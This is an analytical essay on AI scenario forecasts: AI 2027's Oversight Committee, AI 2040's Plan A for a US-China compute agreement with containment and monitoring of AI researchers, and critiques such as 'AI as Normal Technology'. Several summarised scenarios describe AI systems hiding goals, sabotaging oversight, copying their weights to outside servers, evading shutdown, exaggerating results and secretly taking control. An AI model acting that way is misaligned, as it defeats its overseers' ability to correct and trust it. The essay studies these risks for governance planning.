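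According to the AI Futures Project, most of the people it has talked to at leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown. They expect something closer to the race ending, but with AI systems that were never misaligned. The team says that Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. It asks them to publish their own scenarios, even if only ten pages long.

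### The Oversight Committee's power

Solving alignment doesn't settle which people the AI should obey, or what they should ask of it. A forum post, *Outer alignment is the necessary compliment to AI 2027*, argues that this is the biggest gap in the story. AI systems may find it easier than people do to give a successor a chosen set of goals, for instance because they can build the earlier model into the new one. But the post argues that this ability is very unlikely to help people unless they also have an ambitious plan for outer alignment, the problem of choosing which goals to give an AI.

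In the slowdown ending, the full Oversight Committee must approve any change to the Spec, and orders that it formally approves outrank those of individual project leaders. After the merger, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. In March 2028, the members discuss with Safer-3 whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all people or only Americans, but they mostly avoid answering these questions.

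Some members are already imagining a takeover, though they tell themselves they would only be stopping someone else. An executive might fear that the president will make the AI systems loyal to himself personally, while the president might fear an unelected chief executive. A few insiders could secretly train a model to obey them and have it build successors with the same hidden loyalty. If the Spec already told the AI to follow the chief executive's orders, the chief executive could order it to do this, which might not be illegal. Once the military relied on robots, whoever controlled the AI would control the army.

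Several things deter committee members from trying to seize power. Their allies or the AI might betray them. The Spec forbids AI systems from helping with unapproved changes to the goals of future models. Every member can also read the logs of the others' conversations with the most powerful models. Safer-1's readable reasoning would make a hidden loyalty much easier to spot. This protection weakens in February, when OpenBrain moves to Safer-3 and people can no longer read the model's reasoning. Requiring every member to approve changes to the Spec protects members from one another, but it does little to protect people outside the committee if the members agree.

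In the 2028 election, much depends on the committee members' restraint. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee gives both major parties equal access to it. Some members do this on principle, and others because they fear that someone would tell the public if they favored one side. Voters learn little about the arrangement. When OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 in May, it secretly instructs the model to improve public opinion of AI. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI systems, and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. The vice president wins easily.

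By 2030, China's AI systems have helped overthrow its government, and most countries are joining a world government that the United States controls in practice. Poverty has disappeared and medicine is advancing quickly, but a tiny committee still decides what the AI systems do. The AI Futures Project compares the committee to the "Conditioners" in C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. In the race ending, Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart have that role.

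*AI 2027* leaves two outcomes open. The committee may give up control, perhaps because its members split and one side appeals to Congress, whose larger membership is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. Or it may use the AI systems to end democracy, perhaps without violence and while still holding elections. Members who broke the law while rising to power would have an added reason to keep it, because a public with access to superintelligent investigators might discover their crimes.

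Developers could also reduce the danger by training AI systems to follow the law even during a constitutional crisis, publishing the principles that guide the systems' political advice, and sharing powerful capabilities widely enough that no faction has a monopoly. The team expects some powerful people to resist these measures. It thinks the main power struggle would probably happen in 2028, because Safer-4 could already foresee all of this. By 2030, it thinks, the members would know who had won even if the public did not.

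## The longer slowdown proposed in AI 2040

The slowdown in AI 2027 gives OpenBrain about three months to align a model that people can still understand. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives the world about ten years. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to hold back AI research until they know how to align a superintelligence. The agreement delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

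Kokotajlo and colleagues call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. They don't expect governments to adopt it, but the scenario describes what they think would happen if governments did. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not an author this time, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and cheat when it benefits them.

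Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone works out in detail how to carry them out. Writing a plan as a scenario exposes such problems, but it can't show that a government would adopt the plan, because the scenario assumes that one does. AI 2040 compares Plan A with four other American responses, called Plans B, C, D and S. Plan S is the strictest, and its supporters want to stop AI development for perhaps more than 25 years.

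### The agreement and its enforcement

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo sets out four principles:

1. Buy time by forbidding the rapid self-improvement that comes from fully automated AI research.
2. Publish what happens in the data centers that train leading models, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations stay private.
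3. Let companies in many countries catch up, so that no company or government has an overwhelming lead.
4. Make the progress reversible, so that a country gains little by breaking the agreement after years of building chips.

Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to know where the other's chips are. Alexander says controlling new chips is easy because few companies design them and few factories make them. Most existing chips sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could trace most of the rest through sales records. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would then move these chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors could monitor the other's work.

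The monitoring technology would need another one to two years of development. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

The plan's fourth principle is mutually assured compute destruction. Chips keep accumulating during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo thinks that a race resuming after a breakdown could use 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. The two countries therefore arrange in advance to destroy the data centers built since the agreement if it breaks down. America builds its new ones in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of a world war. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running.

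### The permitted pace

ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the scenario, gives dates for each stage. The table combines them with Alexander's account.

| Period | Limit on AI's abilities | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | No new models, but people keep using existing ones | Finding chips and setting up inspections |
| 2030 to 2035 | A ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries | Careful training of stronger models, which everyone can use |
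| 2035 to 2039 | A fixed ceiling at about the level of top human experts | Alignment research by very large numbers of AI systems |
| From 2040 | Gradually lifted if the safety research has succeeded | Aligned AI systems check their successors |

The slowdown limits AI's abilities much more than it limits the economy. In the story, economic output grows about 85% in 2032–33, and countries later trade compute permits to keep growth to one doubling a year. AI does about 85% of all work by 2035, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. The podcast Buying Into the Singularity gives a figure of $10 million for the dividend by 2040.

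The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, which is hard to reconcile with an economy that doubles every year and so grows only fourfold. Alexander says the payment follows compute production, which could grow faster than the economy. Even so, most of the increase would have to come from the government paying out a larger share of output or from the adjustment for falling prices.

### How more time changes the lag

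The slowdown ending needed an enormous speedup of alignment research (a) to meet the condition a × t ≥ A. Plan A instead lengthens the time available (t) to about five years, counting only the period with a fixed ceiling. The table shows the speedup each schedule would need for different invented values of A.

| Alignment work left, at the human pace | Speedup needed in three months | Speedup needed in five years |
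|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20 times | None |
| 15 years | 60 times | 3 times |
| 50 years | 200 times | 10 times |
| 100 years | 400 times | 20 times |

Plan A can therefore succeed even if much of alignment research is hard to automate. In the earlier example, where only half the work is easy to measure, the overall speedup was 3.3. At that rate, five years of research would equal almost 17 years at human pace, and three months would equal 10 months.

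Kokotajlo expects A to be large, partly because a misaligned AI may hide its goals. Researchers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design, and safety measures may use up compute, which makes training take longer. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for people working without AI. But a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could plausibly finish in a few years.

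Plan A still needs AI researchers that people can trust, which was OpenBrain's problem with Agent-3. It starts by containing them. Alexander describes data centers with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards search people for USB drives, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the AI researchers do. People and deliberately misaligned models keep testing the defenses. With less pressure to race, companies can also keep using models whose reasoning people can read.

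The first research task is to make these contained systems honest enough to do alignment research without faking it. Researchers would then use huge numbers of them to look for methods that humans can understand thoroughly, or perhaps prove safe. The ceiling on capabilities stays near human ability because none of these defenses would contain a superintelligence.

The containment addresses sabotage, but Bowkis and colleagues also worry about unintentional mistakes that many AI systems share. Five years give people more time to find such mistakes, and several companies at the frontier provide more independent checks. However, if every company publishes its methods, their models may become more alike and miss more of the same errors.

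### When to go on

Axios reported in July that the authors think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Still, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040.

Alexander separates the decision to give AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons from the decision to build a superintelligence. People make the first decision once they are very confident that the systems are aligned, and AI 2040 gives around 2040 as a rough guess for when that could happen. Elected leaders and the Chinese government still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. Building a superintelligence requires stronger evidence of safety. In the story, the AI systems start building one soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only to keep the plot moving. If the systems said they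 needed until 2100, he would let them wait.

OpenBrain, by contrast, moves on to the unreadable Safer-3 after about a month. But Plan A eventually requires people to trust AI systems with weapons before anyone has proved that a superintelligence can be safe. A mistake at that step could be as hard to undo as the handover to Safer-4.

### What the authors concede

The AI Futures Project's announcement calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". Its authors put the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. Together, these figures give a 4% to 17% chance that such a plan is adopted and avoids total catastrophe. Overall, Kokotajlo doesn't expect people to solve these problems in time.

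The agreement may also collapse. Alexander points out that American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last treaty in 2023, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. This is one reason he doesn't want the slowdown to last fifty years. Another is that chips and training methods keep improving, so a dangerous AI may eventually need so little hardware that no inspector could find it.

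A country could also secretly train a military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss. According to Alexander, the project calculates that such an AI would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The story allows 11 years between the agreement and superintelligence, which leaves little room for error, and an indefinite pause would last longer than the estimated time. However, *Additional research for Plan A* says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

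Forethought examines the danger from chips that pile up during the slowdown, comparing them to dry tinder. If an unrestrained race is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a race that goes 100 times faster after the agreement breaks down can't make matters much worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could cause the explosion that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

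Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger is 10% without an agreement, 2% if the agreement lasts, and 40% if it collapses after years of chip building. If the agreement has a 50% chance of collapsing, signing it raises the danger to 21%. If destroying the new chips would bring the danger after a collapse back down to 10%, signing lowers the danger to 6%. So people who think the danger without an agreement is low have the most reason to demand assurance that the destruction would work.

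### Limiting compute or limiting research

In the LessWrong discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that Plan A restricts the wrong thing. If researchers can still share ideas freely, someone may publish a method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control over giant data centers useless. The commenter wanted to restrict teaching and publishing advanced methods, which is almost the opposite of the plan's second principle. Serious penalties would enforce these restrictions, as they long have in America for military radar and nuclear weapons. Only researchers with security clearances would have access, and American and Chinese officials would work inside each other's laboratories.

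The commenter is right that open publication has driven much of the field's progress. Google published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their models. But others replied that Plan A does try to slow the discovery of better methods, and that AI in the story improves mostly through more compute. Another participant pointed out that this is risky, because if researchers deliberately leave easy discoveries unmade while chips accumulate, a small group that makes one will gain far more from it.

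Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also questioned how likely such a discovery is. One said that sudden improvements in model design that need far less compute than leading models have been rare. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute.

Tom Davidson explains this dependence in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A group with few chips might see the 10% gain and never learn that the idea was important. Davidson was asking a different question, whether AI companies could speed up through software alone, and he concluded that this effect probably wouldn't slow them much. The effect is a better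 reason to doubt that a small group could rediscover the industry's methods than to doubt that it could find a completely new kind of learning, which is what the commenter feared.

One of the plan's authors objected that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety cases. The author was still open to stricter measures if governments had the will and could limit the harm.

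Another participant asked what would happen if officials inside each other's laboratories learned of an extremely efficient method. Both governments could then run a superintelligence on a few hidden chips, and neither would know whether the other had done so. The first commenter answered that secrecy would at least delay the discovery, but still put the probability of human extinction within three years of the discovery at 95%. Inspections fail in this case under either proposal. Restricting publication would make the discovery less likely, but would also leave fewer outsiders able to notice that someone had made it.

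A member of Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, suggested a third option called Plan A*. Governments would let methods improve but sharply limit the supply of chips, which the member thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Fewer chips would also leave less computing power to fuel a rapid AI takeoff.

Another objection is that publishing all research conflicts with protecting it from hackers, and that governments can't make published methods secret again if they change their minds. Plan A would reduce the conflict by still guarding the trained models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the benefit of openness in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would also show which values companies give their models, which nobody outside the Oversight Committee gets to check in AI 2027. But unlike a data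 center, which can be destroyed, published research can't be withdrawn, so this part of Plan A doesn't meet the plan's own fourth principle.

Supporters of a full stop also disagree with the authors about how to use extra time. One supporter, who thought alignment was far harder than the authors do, suggested raising human intelligence before anyone builds a superintelligence. The author who replied expected intelligence enhancement to take at least two generations to spread, and saw other ways to prepare, such as better public debate and lie detectors. The case for Plan S is strongest if alignment needs people wiser than any alive now. Another author acknowledged in a reply that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

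### Whether the danger justifies the cost

Semafor's *View: A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reported that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, had already dismissed the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Plan A doesn't depend on that claim. ITmedia reports that its authors put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% to 30%, and that they also worry about war and a few people holding all the power. Semafor's columnist found the plan far from anti-AI and emphasized the enormous growth it envisions, but describing the pause as lasting "a couple of years" makes the delay sound much shorter than it is.

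Alexander makes the same argument about growth to accelerationists, telling them that if they want a cure for cancer by 2050, Plan A would deliver one by 2035. This can persuade only people who already expect AI to match the most capable humans within a decade. James Pethokoukis, who favors faster growth, is not persuaded. In *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he finds the economic argument weak even for readers who accept the technological one. He also suggests that one plainly absurd premise is enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd.

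He has a good case against relying on the growth figures. The promise to accelerationists depends on them, but the alignment argument mostly doesn't. Even if the economy grew 5% a year instead of 100%, researchers would need time to check whether an AI is honest, and a race between two countries would leave them little. Slower growth would, however, make it harder to persuade people to accept the slowdown.

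A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would happen if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology that improves slowly. Another worried that AI 2040's plan would then delay useful inventions for nothing, and a third answered that AI could still concentrate power. If AI does improve slowly, the plan's ceiling at top human ability would cause little delay, because AI wouldn't reach it soon. The 2029 halt on new models and the limits on better methods would cause more, since they apply however slowly AI is improving.

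### Whether two rivals would agree

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi lists the main criticisms he has seen, starting with the claims that America would never follow the plan and that China wouldn't either. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

Alexander says China's agreement took more time than almost any other part of AI 2040. Chinese leaders would share many of America's fears, and because they are behind, an enforced tie would be an improvement for them. China's consent is therefore easier to believe than America's, since America would give up a lead. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo answers that the leading country has more to fear from AI than from its own nuclear weapons, because its AI systems might turn on it or someone might use them to end its democracy. He compares the necessary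 cooperation to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets.

In 1941, though, both countries faced an enemy that had already attacked them, whereas many politicians don't yet believe in the danger Plan A is meant to address. In 2026 the two governments had agreed only to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

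A reader of the project's announcement raised a political problem that the story leaves out. Once politicians decide that AI companies are too powerful, the simplest campaign promise is to take them over, and laws such as the Defense Production Act might allow it. The reader doubted that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, as happens in Plan A. A takeover might make an agreement with China easier to enforce, but it would violate the third principle, because one government would control its country's most powerful systems.

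The day after AI 2040 came out, Larsen (2026), one of its authors, published *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which called for equally detailed scenarios of rival plans because proposals that stay abstract can hide their difficulties.

Kokotajlo has also changed his mind and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so he expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

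In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed a first step that wouldn't need China's cooperation. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and would then move compute away from capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up Plan A or Plan S.

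## Scenarios built on other assumptions, and the limits of the method

In AI 2027 and AI 2040, AI systems become able to do nearly all AI research, and the stories differ mainly in how governments respond. Other writers start from different assumptions about how far automation goes, who leads it, or how much a laboratory breakthrough can change the outside world. Comparing these scenarios helps show which assumptions make alignment work fall behind.

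### Ten endings from one think tank

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each, which policymakers can use to test their plans. The Centre's team began with 25 factors, kept nine that seemed important and fairly independent of one another, and turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast, and another is whether anyone knows how to align systems that are too capable for people to judge.

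Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team dropped those it found inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Some of its choices are debatable. It ruled out an arms race without automated research because it assumed that governments would not otherwise make AI a national security priority. It also left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policy, not because these futures are unlikely. The number of bad endings therefore does not indicate how likely a bad ending is, and the team gave no probabilities.

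Progress is gradual in two of the scenarios and fast in the other three. Take-off is the closest to AI 2027. By mid-2026, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits the overall speedup to 1.5 times, the same figure AI 2027's rule gives. Research agents learn to exaggerate their results, and safety researchers have to rely on AI tools they don't fully understand. In September 2027, a few employees become worried because the models have stopped breaking rules, which older models often did. Executives ignore their concerns. In the worse ending, many AI systems turn out to be misaligned in different ways. They negotiate, build a joint successor, and solve their own alignment problem in six weeks.

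The Diplomacy scenario explores what a warning can achieve. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. Governments respond with a summit, shared funding for alignment research and, in 2029, an agreement between the United States and China not to release more capable models, though companies may still develop them internally. In one ending, researchers find a reliable way to detect deception, and six months later they learn to use older, aligned models to check newer ones. In the other, the models stop reasoning in readable words, and the ban on releases, which was meant to make AI safer, slows alignment research by keeping outside safety researchers from studying the models.

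### The British government's scenarios and Clymer's story

The British Government Office for Science published a newer set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It describes five futures and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including AI capability, AI security and international cooperation. The officials leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. They give no likelihoods and expect the real future to combine elements of several scenarios.

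In the Take-Off scenario, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task. During training, the leading system has acquired goals of resisting control and gaining influence. It hides these goals and sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but the incidents look isolated and the fixes seem to work. Its reasoning is too opaque to check, and officials dismiss the concerns because China is close behind. The plot is similar to that of AI 2027 but takes place about two years later.

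Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, describes a faster scenario in his story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025). It begins in early 2025 with models that can operate a computer. Training in self-improvement loops then produces a much stronger model, U3, which automates research inside its company. People worry about U3's alignment and can't follow its thoughts, but the company carries on because of commercial and international competition. U3 continues to appear cooperative while it becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of its creators' computer systems.

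The table compares all eleven.

| Source | Scenario | Is AI research automated? | Pace of progress | Who leads | What happens to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Plateau | No | Slows during 2026 | Several companies, with open models close behind | Safeguards hold in one ending; in the other, a group removes an open model's safeguards |
| Centre for Future Generations | Big AI | Partly, with research 50% faster | Steady | Five American companies | Smaller models monitor the agents well enough to satisfy regulators |
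| Centre for Future Generations | Diplomacy | Increasingly | Fast, with interruptions | American companies, with China also advancing | Gets more money after an incident, but succeeds in only one ending |
| Centre for Future Generations | Arms race | Mostly, in government projects | Fast | The United States, narrowly ahead of China | Governments push it aside |
| Centre for Future Generations | Take-off | Almost entirely by 2028 | Very fast | One American and one Chinese company | Companies postpone it |
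| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn | No, only sped up | Slows after 2028 | The United States, narrowly | Funding cuts hold it back, but harm is limited |
| Government Office for Science | Open Frontier | No, only sped up | Slows after 2028 | Many companies and countries | Funding cuts hold it back, and rogue systems cause outages |
| Government Office for Science | Augmented Growth | Largely, with diminishing returns | Rapid | Several American companies | Advances after dangerous incidents |
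| Government Office for Science | Transformation Economy | Largely, with diminishing returns | Rapid | Two American companies | Mostly succeeds, though misuse continues |
| Government Office for Science | Take-Off | Yes | Accelerates sharply | An American public-private partnership | A race pushes it aside |
| Clymer | U3 | Yes | About two years to takeover | One company | The company largely ignores warnings |

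Safety work can lag even when AI doesn't automate research. In both of the British scenarios where progress slows, investors pull back and safety research loses funding too. In Open Frontier, rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown even though AI still can't do open-ended research. Automation also doesn't always cause a lag. In Augmented Growth, AI does a large share of the research and progress stays rapid, yet security gets the highest score. Dangerous incidents have pushed developers to make AI safer, defensive AI stops most large-scale misuse, and allied countries share safety standards.

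The similarity of the fast scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on the same people's judgment and so aren't independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland both advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used AI 2027's compute forecast as an upper limit and consulted Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

Clymer's dates now look too early. The events in his story would have to finish by early 2027. In late 2026, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but people still set its main directions, and nobody had shown that a model was secretly running the company's systems. The pressure to ignore warnings, however, doesn't depend on the story's dates.

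### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI will soon become an independent actor that people struggle to control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label doesn't imply small effects. They object that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2025).

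*AI as Normal Technology* bases its forecast of slow change on how inventions spread. Narayanan's slides of that name separate the invention of a method from the products built on it, the early use of those products, and the longer process in which people and organizations adapt. For example, a language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. Early users build simple apps with the editor, but much wider adaptation is needed before everyone has highly personalized software. These steps take different amounts of time, and a high test score shows progress only on the first. A capable model is still far from a useful product, partly because a business needs a system that does the task reliably, not just sometimes.

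Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think a system's power over its surroundings matters more than its intelligence, and that people can keep increasing their own power by using AI. They expect people to stay in control through ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access, and they expect this oversight to make up more of human work. They would also put defenses where harm occurs. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message, but a request to write a polite email often doesn't show how the sender plans to use it.

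They advise policymakers to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. According to course notes from Aalborg University, Denmark could mostly adapt its existing regulations if AI is a normal technology but might need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

The best reply is Alexander's to Murray, that an intelligence explosion inside a company doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. Diffusion inside AI companies has been quick, as the growing share of AI-led research at Anthropic shows. Public use has also grown quickly. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. But weekly use is only early adoption, and it is weak evidence of how long hospitals or courts will take to reorganize around AI.

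This reply understates the strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. OpenAI's Control Room is the kind of ordinary safety engineering they recommend. But it works only if someone recognizes the problem, and people read only a tiny fraction of what agents do at the leading companies. If a capable system hid its intentions, people might have the means to control it but not know when to use them.

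The two writers have kept their position. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, their essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that readers who changed their minds because of it might have misunderstood the thesis. By the same logic, one impressive model can't refute the thesis. The guide acknowledges that opposing worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. Better tests would be whether companies hand over research decisions to AI and whether they can take them back.

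In 2026 a forum essay, *AI is not normal technology*, suggested that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the original's popularity, but it isn't evidence against its argument. A commenter noted that much of the forum essay's case repeats Alexander's earlier reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their argument into a book.

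### Whether defenses would advance too

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts more of AI 2027's premise but disputes its ending. In a July 2025 essay, he argued that a world with superhuman science would also have much better defenses against a hostile AI than humanity has today. Kokotajlo reposted the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) to add his own comments.

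The Centre for Future Generations gives an example of such defenses in its Take-off scenario. Terrorists use an open AI model to design a virus and release it at an airport. Intelligence agencies with their own superintelligent systems notice the signs, flights stop in time, and a lockdown contains the outbreak. Governments then monitor wastewater, speed up vaccine development and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. A dozen hidden bioweapons would be less effective in that world than AI 2027 implies.

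But in the same scenario's worse ending, people lose control because most of the advanced AI systems, including those they depend on, were misaligned all along. AI 2027 also relies on this. By the time Consensus-1 attacks, AI systems have captured the government and the media, so they would also control the detectors, the vaccine factories and the robots. Buterin's argument works well against a terrorist or one rogue system, but is much weaker if people have handed the defenses to the attacker. It is strongest when many AI systems serve different people, because some of them would have reason to raise the alarm.

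Whether many systems stay competitive depends on how progress accelerates. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between their abilities stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose two AI developers' abilities double every year and one is two months ahead. The leader will always be 2^(2/12), or 1.12, times as capable. If instead ability is inversely proportional to the number of months left before some limit, and the leader has 12 months left and its rival 14, the ratio starts at 1.17 and reaches 2 after ten months and 3 after eleven. Buterin's worst case is a sudden discovery that lets one developer expand before anyone else can copy it.

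AI 2027 assumes faster-than-exponential growth, but stolen weights and a similar acceleration in China keep the Chinese project close behind. The scenario therefore depends on the Chinese system being misaligned as well. Buterin has more recently become interested in what he calls "sanctuary technology", which *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) describes as systems that provide safety and coordination without removing people's freedom. The conversation also covers the danger of relying too much on AI, which is how people lose control in AI 2027.

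### Whether today's systems can become researchers

Gary Marcus doubts the early events in AI 2027 more than the later ones. He has argued for years that language models imitate reasoning without doing it reliably, especially in situations unlike their training, and that more computing power won't fix this. If he is right, companies will not get a dependable AI researcher from the current approach, and the scenario's later events will not follow. A press report in January 2026 still listed him among those who dismissed the scenario as fiction.

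In a discussion with Second Thoughts, Lifland answered this kind of objection by saying that large coding projects require judgment, such as choosing an approach or noticing that it isn't working. He expects AI systems that acquire this judgment to apply it to other work. Second Thoughts points out that if he is wrong, an AI that can do all of AI research would take longer to build and would then need further development to match people in other fields.

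The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. METR found AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, which Marcus's view gives little reason to expect. But in Naam's records, AI succeeds reliably only on short real-world tasks. If the remaining weaknesses persist, AI systems should develop roughly as the Plateau and Slow Burn scenarios describe, excelling where a computer can check the answer and remaining unreliable elsewhere.

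### How likely a detailed story can be

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a reader who finds every step convincing should still think the whole story unlikely.

The multiplication is exact only because each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened. If readers judge each step separately, they may be counting the same uncertainty ten times. One cause, such as faster progress in automated research, could make all ten steps likely at once. If the steps always happened together, the chance of the whole story would be 80%.

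Some steps also matter much more than others. Second Thoughts lists five conditions for superintelligence to arrive on AI 2027's schedule. AI has to speed up its own development enormously, become good at a wide range of skills, and learn them without much feedback from the outside world. People have to build the first powerful research tools largely without AI's help, and no serious unexpected obstacle can arise. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is 33%. At 60% each, it is 8%. Changing Agent-4's exact goals or the Oversight Committee's votes would alter the story without affecting any of these conditions.

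Many different stories can also lead to the same outcome. If ten endings each had a 10% chance and people lost control in three of them, the chance of losing control would be 30%, even though each ending is unlikely. The joint-probability argument is therefore evidence against the exact sequence of events in AI 2027, but it is much weaker evidence about whether alignment research will lag, which could happen in any year and under any president.

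Second Thoughts adds that surprises usually delay complicated projects. Kokotajlo answered that this is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, and that the team's model includes terms for unexpected delays. Progress ran behind the scenario in 2025, but by late 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that AI was contributing more to research than the scenario had predicted.

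### Vivid stories and weak sources

Adding details to a story makes it less likely but can make it seem more likely. In a 1982 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Forecasters who were asked about a break accompanied by a Soviet invasion of Poland rated it more likely than others rated a break for any reason. A 15,000-word scenario written like a thriller may have a much stronger effect, even if its authors state their uncertainty clearly.

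Scenario writers can also skip over the things they know least about. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that writers of "speculative non-fiction" treat artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas, like an alchemist's solvent that will dissolve human institutions. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, for example, the president merges five rival AI projects into OpenBrain within weeks. This objection applies less to the scenario's account of research inside a company, which is far more detailed.

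AI 2027's links and supplements can make a prediction look better supported than it is. One critic checked the source linked from a sentence about earlier, minor successes in "self-improvement for general intelligence". It was an early report on training a model by breaking hard problems into easier ones. The researchers tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and left real-world tasks to future work. The critic says AI 2027 repeatedly misrepresents its sources in this way.

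The criticism of this link is fair, since the report contains no evidence about general intelligence. It doesn't refute the prediction, which concerns a method that works much better in 2027 than it did when the report was written. As one reader replied, nobody can cite a paper from the future. But a note could have explained that the link shows where the idea came from, not that it works. Establishing the broader charge of repeated misrepresentation would require checking the other links, not just this one.

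### Whether a story can encourage a race

A scenario might help bring about the events it warns of. Officials who accept AI 2027's claim that a lead of a few months could decide who controls the world, but doubt that the AI will be misaligned, may see the scenario as a reason to race. The Centre for Future Generations' Arms race scenario begins when both governments come to a similar belief, that advanced AI is the key to military superiority and global influence, and safety falls behind as they respond.

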